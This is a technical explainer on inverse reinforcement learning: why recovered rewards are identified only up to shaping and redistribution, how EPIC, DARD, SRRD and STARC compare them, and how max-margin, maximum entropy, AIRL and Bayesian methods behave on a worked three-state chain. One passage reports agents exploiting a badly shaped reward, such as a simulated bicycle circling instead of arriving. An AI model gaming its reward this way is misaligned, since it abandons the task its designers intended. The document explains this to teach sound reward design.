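# Comparing the rewards that different inverse reinforcement learning algorithms recover: EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC distances

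## Why recovered rewards cannot be compared number by number

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that makes sense of observed behaviour, usually recorded demonstrations by an expert. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent can do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application to helicopter flight. Researchers recovered a reward over 24 features from recordings of an expert operator, then used reinforcement learning on that reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The case for recovering a reward rather than copying the operator's control movements directly is that a small change in the environment, such as in the amount of noise, can make a copied policy useless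 while the reward stays as good as before.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls inverse reinforcement learning inherently ill-posed because several reward functions may induce the same optimal policy. Two algorithms given the same demonstrations will therefore usually return different reward functions, and the raw numbers are a poor guide to whether the difference is meaningful.

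The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the dynamics $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$ (the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$), a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ has the return

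$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

so a reward that comes one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. The value $V(s)$ of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and an optimal policy is one that maximises expected return. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm receives all of this except $R$, together with the demonstrations, and outputs a recovered reward. Nothing in the statement singles out one answer. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that even a reward of zero everywhere explains any demonstrations at all, since every policy is optimal for it.

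### Rescaling and potential shaping

A small example has three states in a line, 1, 2 and 3, and two actions, left and right. Moves are deterministic, and moving left from state 1 or right from state 3 leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. The reward $R_1$ is 1 for any transition that ends in state 3 and 0 for the rest. Here is $R_1$ next to a second reward, $R_2$.

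| Move | $R_1$ | Shaping term | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left, to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, right, to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, left, to 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 2, right, to 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3, left, to 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3, right, to 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The two rewards assign different numbers to every move, but they have the same optimal policy, which is to go right everywhere. Under $R_1$, going right from states 1, 2 and 3 is worth 1, 2 and 2, while stepping left first and then going right is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Under $R_2$, going right is worth 0, −2 and 0, and stepping left first is worth −1, −5 and −2. Going right is therefore better by 0.5, 1.5 and 1 under $R_1$, and by exactly twice as much under $R_2$. Someone who saw only the last column would probably guess instead that the demonstrator was trying to get from state 1 to state 2, the only move with a positive number, and disliked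 entering state 3.

The recipe for $R_2$ explains this. It is $2R_1$ plus a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state; here $\Phi(1)=2$, $\Phi(2)=6$ and $\Phi(3)=4$. Adding such a term is potential shaping. Its total contribution over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

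because the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign and the same discount. As $T$ grows the first term on the right goes to zero (for bounded $\Phi$), which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, and no policy can do anything about where it starts. So for every policy the new value is $2V(s) - \Phi(s)$. From state 1, going right, the agent collects 1, then −2, then nothing more, for a return of $1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$, which is indeed $2 \times 1 - 2$.

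The shift by $-\Phi(s)$ is the same for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is also harmless, because it is potential shaping with $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that these changes preserve the optimal policy. They also proved a converse: any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes something more about the decision process. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, gave a sharper version of the converse. For any additive change that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some dynamics for which no policy is optimal both before and after the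 change. This guarantees only that such a case exists, so a change outside the safe class can still be harmless in the one environment at hand. That possibility causes much of the difficulty in comparing recovered rewards.

Klassen's example of an unsafe change is a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, arrival gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal and leaves the other rewards unchanged. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1 and the best plan is never to arrive. A potential would have subtracted 3 on the step back, so the round trip would total −2, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The theorem's classical guarantee,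 as Bahrpeyma (2026) states it in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also requires a potential that does not vary over time.

In the chain example, the Euclidean distance between the columns for $R_1$ and $R_2$ over the six moves is $\sqrt{38}$, about 6.2. The distance between $R_1$ and its negative, $-R_1$, which makes state 3 the one place to avoid, is only $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8. The reward with the opposite preferences is therefore much closer to $R_1$ than $R_2$ is. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the general case. Rewards that rank all policies alike can be arbitrarily far apart, as $R$ and $cR$ are for large $c$, and rewards that rank them in opposite orders can be arbitrarily close, as $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ are for small $\epsilon$. Using correlation instead removes the effect of scale but not of shaping. The correlation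 between $R_1$ and $R_2$ over the six moves is 0.125, which makes the two rewards look nearly unrelated.

### Next-state redistribution

Potential shaping is safe under any dynamics. There is another way to alter a reward that is safe only while the dynamics stay fixed, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave it a name, S'-redistribution, here next-state redistribution. Two rewards $R$ and $R'$ differ by it if

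$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big]$$

for every state and action. The expected reward of each action stays the same, and so therefore does the expected return of each policy, but the reward can move freely between the possible outcomes. On outcomes that cannot happen it can be anything whatever.

Suppose the chain becomes slippery, so that going right from state 2 reaches state 3 with probability 0.8 and slides back to state 1 with probability 0.2. Under $R_1$ this action has expected reward 0.8. If we change the reward for reaching state 3 from state 2 to −2, and the reward for sliding back to 12, the expected reward is still $0.8 \times (-2) + 0.2 \times 12 = 0.8$, and right is still the best action. If the chain then stops being slippery, so that the action always succeeds, right remains best under $R_1$. Under the altered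 reward, however, going right from state 2 gives a reward of −2 immediately and a discounted 1 afterwards, a total of −1. An optimal agent that starts in state 1 or 2 therefore never enters state 3, because it gets 0 by staying where it is.

The effect can be much larger than in this example. Skalse and colleagues prove that a redistributed reward can be chosen to have any expected value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. In this sense, a reward recovered in a simulator has no guarantee when it is used on a real robot whose joints behave slightly differently. The result applies only if the reward can vary with the next state, because there is nothing to redistribute when $R$ is a function of state and action only.

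Even infinitely many demonstrations leave this freedom open. Skalse and colleagues work out how much a policy reveals about the reward under different assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses actions. If the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, at a known rate, then full knowledge of the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals less, because its choices don't show how much worse the alternatives were, and any reward that makes the same actions optimal fits equally well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions, with rewards that depend only on state and action. For fixed dynamics, it finds that the reward is determined up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on events the optimal policy never visits.

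Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves, under its own model of the demonstrator, that any reward that solves its version of the problem gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided the dynamics and the discount factor do not change. Exact recovery matters when the dynamics differ or when someone wants to interpret the structure of the reward itself. Skalse and Abate proved that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive rescaling and next-state redistribution, a result that Skalse and colleagues use in the STARC paper.

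### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

Since comparing reward values directly can mislead, the obvious alternative is to compare the behaviour the rewards lead to. Counting the states in which two policies choose differently is too crude, as Arora and Doshi observe, because a single wrong action at a critical state can ruin the task. The usual measure of how much the difference matters is regret, the return lost under one reward by following a policy optimised for another. In the deterministic chain, a policy optimised for $-R_1$ never enters state 3 and gets no return under $R_1$, so its regret from states 1, 2 and 3 is 1, 2 and 2, the maximum return achievable from each state. Raw regret grows with the scale of the reward, so the STARC paper normalises it by the gap between the best and the worst achievable return. On that scale, the policy for $-R_1$ has a regret of 1, the maximum.

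Rollout evaluation trains a policy on the recovered reward and examines what the policy does, or scores it under the true reward if that is available. According to Gleave and colleagues, most earlier work on learned rewards relied on this method. It often takes a lot of computation, since each reward needs its own training run, and it can go wrong in two directions.

A good reward can still produce a policy that behaves badly, because reinforcement learning does not always succeed. The policy's rollouts therefore do not show whether the reward was wrong or the optimiser failed to find behaviour that scores well under the reward.

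A bad reward can also perform well in testing. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, and a user who prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. In testing, the agent goes to A, as the user wishes, so its regret is zero. If A is out of reach at deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Watching the agent in the original environment could not have exposed the fault, because the ranking of B and C never affected its behaviour there. They also construct a less artificial pair of rewards on a 3 × 3 grid with a penalised "cliff". Both rewards have the same optimal policy when moves are deterministic, but when the agent may slip, only one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile.

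How good a recovered reward looks can even depend on which policy is tested. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a reward and a policy together. Those policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained directly on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The recovered rewards were probably reasonable along the paths the original policies took but poor in other parts of the maze, which a new policy has to pass through while it learns.

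One could check the recovered reward's predictions on a held-out set of transitions without training a policy. This takes less compute, but it only establishes accuracy on transitions like those in the set, and a policy that optimises the reward will tend to produce different ones.

### Distances that can be zero

The remaining option is to compare the reward functions directly, with a distance that ignores the harmless changes. A standard mathematical distance, called a metric, is never negative, gives $d(x,x)=0$, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$. It must also be positive whenever its two arguments differ. This last requirement is wrong for rewards, because it forces every metric to assign a positive distance to $R_1$ and $R_2$, which are different functions but have the same optimal policies in every environment. A pseudometric drops only that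 requirement.

The distance is still symmetric, so the result does not depend on which algorithm's output is listed first. It also still satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to query. One can build a proxy once, within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, and any recovered reward's distance to the truth is then at most its distance to the proxy plus $\epsilon$.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, presents three of these distances as ways to evaluate a reward without training a policy. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) removes potential shaping from the rewards and correlates what remains. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) does something similar but uses information about the dynamics. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances for a fixed environment that also ignores next-state redistribution.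 SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) is a variant for samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

When several algorithms recover rewards from one set of demonstrations, only some of the differences between those rewards matter. Differences in scale and shaping do not. Differences by next-state redistribution matter if the dynamics might change, and any other difference can alter the ranking of policies even if the dynamics stay the same. Usually there is no true reward to check against. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering the recovered rewards, and argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at it. This argument is weaker when there is only one set of demonstrations. If the expert never visited some part of the environment, the demonstrations contain no evidence about it, and the algorithms may agree there only because they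 share the same default.

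## Recovering rewards from the same demonstrations with four kinds of algorithm

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm usually has to return one reward, although many fit the demonstrations. It therefore needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, which determines which rewards fit, and a rule for picking one of them. The main families of algorithm differ in both the model and the rule.

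The three-state chain is small enough that we can work out what each family returns. Suppose an expert goes right with probability 0.75 in state 1, 0.9 in state 2 and 0.75 in state 3, and that there are enough demonstrations to estimate these probabilities exactly. Moves are deterministic and $\gamma = 0.5$, as before.

Several of the algorithms look for a state-only reward, which gives the agent $R(s)$ whenever it acts in state $s$. A triple such as (0, 0, 1) lists the reward's values in states 1, 2 and 3. This convention differs slightly from that of $R_1$, which gave 1 on arrival in state 3, but the difference is harmless because adding potential shaping with $\Phi = (0,0,1)$ to the state-only reward (0, 0, 1) produces exactly half of $R_1$.

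### Maximum margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. In the chain, this reduces the expert to the policy "go right everywhere", so the frequency of left moves is not used.

With a state-only reward, both actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so only the next state matters. An action is optimal if and only if the expected value of the state it leads to is at least as high as for any other action, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the Bellman equation. In matrix form, with $P_*$ for the transition matrix of the expert's actions and $P_a$ for that of an alternative action, the condition is

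$$(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R \ge 0 .$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1}R$ is the vector of values under the expert's policy. In the chain these values are

$$V(3) = 2R(3), \quad V(2) = R(2)+R(3), \quad V(1) = R(1) + \tfrac12 R(2) + \tfrac12 R(3),$$

and the gaps between going right and going left are

$$V(2)-V(1) = -R(1)+\tfrac12 R(2)+\tfrac12 R(3),$$
$$V(3)-V(1) = -R(1)-\tfrac12 R(2)+\tfrac32 R(3),$$
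$$V(3)-V(2) = R(3)-R(2).$$

All three must be non-negative. The zero reward passes, as do many others, so Ng and Russell add a preference for large gaps and small rewards. Their linear programme maximises the sum of the gaps minus $\lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$, an L1 penalty, with each reward confined to a fixed range. If the range is $[-1,1]$, the chain's objective is

$$-2R(1) - R(2) + 3R(3) - \lambda\big(|R(1)|+|R(2)|+|R(3)|\big).$$

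Each state can be handled separately. Its reward is at the end of the range if the absolute value of the coefficient is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. For $\lambda$ below 1 the solution is (−1, −1, 1), between 1 and 2 it is (−1, 0, 1), and between 2 and 3 it is (0, 0, 1). Above 3 the only solution is the zero reward. The three non-zero solutions also satisfy the optimality condition, with every gap strictly positive.

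According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and a larger coefficient makes the reward simpler. The number of non-zero entries in the chain does fall from three to two to one. But (−1, −1, 1) is twice (0, 0, 1) minus 1, so the weakest and strongest useful penalties give the same reward up to scale and a constant, and only the middle range gives a different one. Adding a constant to a reward can change its L1 norm but has no effect on behaviour, so a sparse reward is not necessarily simpler in any sense that matters to an agent.

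The margin can also be defined in other ways. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that maximises the gap between the expert's performance and that of the second-best policy, measured from a fixed starting state. From state 1 in the chain, with the same range and no penalty, the second-best policy goes right until it reaches state 3 and then steps left. Its shortfall is $(R(3)-R(2))/6$, which is largest at $R(2)=-1$ and $R(3)=1$. The reward of state 1 can then be anything from −1 to −1/3 without reducing the margin, so this version doesn't determine a single reward.

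Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, uses rewards that are weighted sums of features. It looks for the smallest weights for which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is, and it allows some violations but penalises them. The aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Ratliff and colleagues explicitly do not try to estimate the true underlying reward, so it is probably a mistake to read too much into the weights the method returns.

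### Maximum causal entropy

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart developed in 2010, makes use of the left moves. Its demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its choices. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the behaviour follows from "soft" values:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)} .$$

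The demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability, and that probability falls exponentially as the action gets worse. A larger weight on the entropy bonus makes these probabilities more even, and as the weight goes to zero the demonstrator becomes an ordinary optimal agent.

The standard version writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and picks the weights that make the demonstrated actions most likely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gradient of this likelihood is the expert's expected feature totals minus the current model's, so training stops when the two match. The resulting policy has the greatest causal entropy of all policies that match the expert's feature totals, meaning that its choices are the most random given what has happened so far.

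Economists reached the same method from different assumptions. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from the 1980s, assumes that people always choose the best action but that each action comes with a random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the exponential form above. Sanghvi and colleagues prove that the two methods are then equivalent when the reward is linear in the features.

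For a state-only reward in the chain, the features are three indicators, one per state. The reward of the current state cancels when we compare the two actions, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{right}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{left}\mid s)} = \gamma\big(V(s_{\text{right}}) - V(s_{\text{left}})\big),$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{left}}$ are the states the two actions lead to. The left-hand sides are $\ln 3$, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 3$. With $\gamma=0.5$ this gives $V(2)-V(1)=\ln 9$, $V(3)-V(1)=\ln 81$ and $V(3)-V(2)=\ln 9$. If we set $V(1)=0$, the values are $(0, \ln 9, \ln 81)$, and the reward follows from $R(s) = \log\pi(\text{right}\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s_{\text{right}})$:

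$$R = (\ln 0.25,\ \ln 0.9,\ \ln 6.75) \approx (-1.39,\ -0.11,\ 1.91).$$

A different choice of $V(1)$ only adds a constant to all three.

The three equations for $V$ happen to agree, since $\ln 9 + \ln 9 = \ln 81$. If the expert had gone right with probability 0.75 in state 2 as well, the middle equation would have required $V(3)-V(1)=\ln 9$, and no state-only reward could have produced the behaviour. The algorithm would still have returned the state-only reward that fit best.

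In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) describe the maximum entropy answer as the "most non-committal" consistent reward and say that the principle yields unique reward parameters. They are discussing Ziebart's 2008 model, which gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its probability under the dynamics times $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. They prove that, among the distributions that match the expert's feature totals, this one is closest to the dynamics alone in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

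However, this uniqueness depends on the features. With three state indicators, the chain's reward is unique up to a constant. With six indicators, one for each state-action pair, every shaped version of the reward gives the same policy and therefore the same likelihood, so the maximum is a flat region. The reward the algorithm returns then depends on how it searches.

In gradient ascent on the causal entropy model, the gradient compares discounted feature totals from the same starting states. Any shaping term has the same expected total, $-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$, under the expert and the model, so the gradient has no component in any shaping direction. An exact run that starts from zero weights ends at the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the demonstrations. In the chain, this reward is −0.75 for left and −0.05 for right in state 1, −0.85 and 0.80 in state 2, and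 −0.05 and 0.90 in state 3. The principle of maximum entropy gives no reason to prefer this reward to the other solutions.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this kind of choice deliberately. It first estimates the expert's policy from the demonstrations, then reconstructs a least-squares representative of the rewards that fit. The demonstrations cannot determine the shaping, so choosing a representative gives the estimator a definite target.

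Cao and colleagues raise a different concern about the 2008 trajectory model. They read it as implying that $\pi(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{R(s,a)}$, which would describe a demonstrator who ignores the future. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Snoswell and colleagues, who treat the distribution as a policy that can vary from step to step. They normalise it over whole trajectories, so later rewards do affect earlier choices. The disagreement is a reason to check which model an implementation uses, because the term "maximum entropy" does not specify one.

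### What the demonstrations determine

The calculation for the chain is a special case of a theorem by Cao and colleagues. For a demonstrator with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the rewards that produce a policy $\pi$ in a given environment are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

for any function $V$ of the state. Whichever $V$ we choose turns out to be the soft value function of the resulting reward. (For a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the logarithm is multiplied by $\lambda$.) The formula is potential shaping of $\log\pi$, with $\Phi = -V$ and an average over next states.

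Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one value per state. The chain has six rewards, three known probabilities and three free values. According to Cao and colleagues, the basic difficulty is that a choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of the next state, and knowing one policy is not enough to separate them.

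One way to remove the freedom is to restrict the reward to states. Some state-only reward must be consistent with the policy, as the agreement of the three equations established for the chain, and that reward must be unique up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state has actions leading to each of them, or if a series of such pairs connects them. In a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Here state 1 leads to states 1 and 2, and state 2 leads to states 1 and 3, so all the states are linked.

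More varied demonstrations also help, including when the reward depends on the action. Two experts with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics typically determine that reward up to a constant. In the chain, a second expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ would be enough. Even one expert can be enough if there is a deadline, the reward does not change over time, and the observer knows the final payoff and the expert's policy at every number of steps remaining. Starting from state 1 in the chain, three decisions suffice. These results assume exact policies. In practice, as Cao and colleagues note, the equations for $V$ can be so poorly conditioned that small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

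For an optimal demonstrator, whose choices hide how much worse the alternatives are, Skalse and colleagues give the exact set of rewards that fit. If we know every optimal action in every state, they are the rewards for which some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the optimal actions. In other words, the expected reward is $\Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')]$ minus a penalty, which is zero for optimal actions and any positive number for the rest. In the chain there are three free values of $\Psi$ and three free penalties, as many as there are rewards. Optimal behaviour therefore rules rewards out only by inequalities.

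We can infer even less about the rewards if we see only trajectories. An optimal expert that starts in state 3 stays there, so we learn almost nothing from its demonstrations about the rewards in states 1 and 2, except that they can't be high enough to make leaving worthwhile.

Identifying the reward doesn't require the choice probabilities to have an exponential form. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that replacing entropy with any other differentiable, strongly convex function of the policy changes the recovered reward but not the conditions for identifying it. The result doesn't cover deterministic experts or epsilon-greedy ones, which choose the best action most of the time and otherwise act at random.

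*Offline Inverse RL* describes a 2021 reformulation by Metelli and colleagues, in which the task is to compute the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations rather than choose one. One can then apply any selection rule to that set.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Solving for soft values at every step is impractical in large environments with unknown dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this step with a contest between two networks. The method, AIRL, uses the same entropy-seeking demonstrator. A policy generates behaviour, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert:

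$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)} .$$

Training alternates between two updates. The discriminator learns the function $f$ by logistic regression on expert data and policy samples. The policy then trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$.

Suppose training reaches its ideal end point, where the policy matches the expert exactly. The optimal discriminator then outputs one half everywhere, which requires $e^{f} = \pi$, so the recovered reward is $f(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$. For the chain, this gives −1.39 for left and −0.29 for right in states 1 and 3, and −2.30 for left and −0.11 for right in state 2. This reward is the solution with $V=0$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues.

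(GAIL, an earlier method with a similar contest, puts no such structure on its discriminator. When that discriminator outputs one half everywhere, it contains no reward to extract.)

Although $\log\pi$ is a correct reward for the original environment, it scores each action by how often the expert took it there. If someone swaps the chain's controls, so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent that maximises $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ keeps choosing "right" and ends up in state 1. An agent that maximises the state-only reward $(\ln 0.25, \ln 0.9, \ln 6.75)$ would learn the new controls and go to state 3.

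This is consistent with potential shaping being safe under any dynamics, as Fu and colleagues explain. A shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ that depends on the actual next state adjusts when the dynamics change. If an algorithm stores the same term as a function of state and action, the term has the old dynamics built in and is no longer potential shaping after a change.

Their remedy is to use the next state explicitly. The state-only form of AIRL sets

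$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

and takes $g$ as the recovered reward. In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, $g$ equals that reward up to a constant at the optimum, and $h$ equals the soft value function up to a constant. Since $f$ must still equal $\log\pi$, the chain yields the same equations as before. So $g$ is the state-only maximum entropy reward and $h$ is $(0, \ln 9, \ln 81)$, each up to a constant.

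The environment must also satisfy a decomposability condition, which Fu and colleagues state as being able to separate functions of the current state from functions of the next. Cao and colleagues object that the role of actions in this condition is unclear, and that the condition is insufficient under some readings. They correct it with their condition on linked states. An environment with only one action is a counterexample to careless statements of the result, because nobody can learn a reward from an agent that has no choices.

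The shaping term's guarantee depends on restricting $g$ to states. If $g$ may also depend on the action, as the general form of AIRL permits, then every $h$ gives a valid split of $\log\pi$, and the shaping term guarantees nothing. But a state-only $g$ cannot represent a penalty for an action, such as using fuel. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) also notes that training a state-only $g$ requires the actual next state, which is often unavailable in offline or partially observed problems without a faithful simulator, and uses the state-action form for this reason.

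### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not pick a reward. They combine a prior distribution over rewards with the evidence of the expert's actions and compute a posterior distribution:

$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(R)\prod_{(s,a)} \pi_R(a\mid s),$$

where the product runs over the demonstrated choices and $\pi_R$ is the behaviour expected from an expert with reward $R$. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q_*(s,a)}$. Here $Q_*(s,a)$ is the return from taking the action and playing optimally ever after, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. Skalse and colleagues call such an expert Boltzmann-rational. It differs from the causal entropy expert because its estimate of the future assumes no more mistakes, even though it goes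 on making them.

This changes the reward recovered on the chain. With $\beta=1$ and the same action probabilities, the state-only reward that exactly reproduces a Boltzmann-rational expert is $\ln 3\times(-1, 0, 2)$, about (−1.10, 0, 2.20), again up to a constant. The causal entropy model gave (−1.39, −0.11, 1.91), which differs from it by more than scale and a constant.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to the three maximum-margin rewards and none to any other. We observe 20 choices in each state, with 5 left moves in state 1, 2 in state 2 and 5 in state 3. With $\beta=1$, the posterior probabilities are 66% for (−1, −1, 1), 32% for (−1, 0, 1) and 2% for (0, 0, 1). With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, the probability of (−1, −1, 1) is above 99.9%, but only because the prior excludes rewards that fit the choices better. Under (−1, −1, 1), the probabilities of moving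 right in the three states are 0.62, 0.82 and 0.73, while the observed frequencies are 0.75, 0.9 and 0.75.

The reward (0, 0, 1) has a low probability even though it implies the same preferences as the most probable reward, (−1, −1, 1). Its gaps are half as large, so at a fixed $\beta$ it predicts more mistakes than the expert made. With $\beta = 2$ it would make exactly the same predictions as (−1, −1, 1) with $\beta = 1$, so the scale of the reward and the reliability of the expert can't be separated from behaviour alone.

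More data does not remove the ambiguity due to shaping. If two rewards predict identical behaviour, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the prior. The prior therefore determines which of these rewards is favoured, as the margin, the features or the form of the discriminator does in the other families. The prior at least makes this choice explicit, and the posterior shows the remaining uncertainty. To compare the result with a single reward from another algorithm, one still has to summarise the posterior, for example by its mean.

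### The recovered rewards side by side

The table lists what the algorithms with a single output give for each move in the chain.

| Move | Max margin, $\lambda<1$ | Max margin, $1<\lambda<2$ | Max margin, $2<\lambda<3$ | Max entropy, state-only | AIRL, state-action | Max entropy, state-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| 1, right | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
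| 2, left | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.85 |
| 2, right | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| 3, left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.91 | −1.39 | −0.05 |
| 3, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.91 | −0.29 | 0.90 |

Going right everywhere is optimal under the reward in every column. Although they look different, the two maximum entropy columns and the AIRL column are the same up to potential shaping, so a suitable distance between any two of them is zero.

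The state-only rewards are easier to compare if we shift and rescale each one so that state 1 gets 0 and state 3 gets 1. In this chain, adding a constant is the only potential shaping that keeps a reward state-only, so any remaining difference is not due to shaping or scale. State 2 then gets 0 under (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), 0.5 under (−1, 0, 1), 0.39 under maximum causal entropy and 0.33 under the Boltzmann-rational model.

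These differences don't affect the optimal policy in the original chain, but they could in another environment. Suppose an agent must choose between going to state 2 for certain and a gamble that leads to state 3 with probability 0.35 and to state 1 otherwise, and then stays where it lands. An agent with the maximum causal entropy reward chooses state 2, because state 2 is worth 0.39 and the gamble is worth 0.35. An agent with the Boltzmann-rational reward takes the gamble. Each reward reproduces the demonstrations perfectly under its own model of the expert.

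### Keeping the comparison fair

Recovered rewards differ partly because of the algorithms and partly because of how they were run, so we can attribute a difference to the algorithms only if the rest of the setup is the same.

All algorithms need the same demonstrations, including the same starting states and trajectory lengths, because sampling noise affects them differently. The probability that the expert never goes left in 20 visits to state 2 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. When this happens, the maximum-margin reward is unaffected, but the estimate of $\log\pi(\text{left}\mid 2)$ goes to minus infinity, and any finite number AIRL returns is determined by its regularisation and stopping time.

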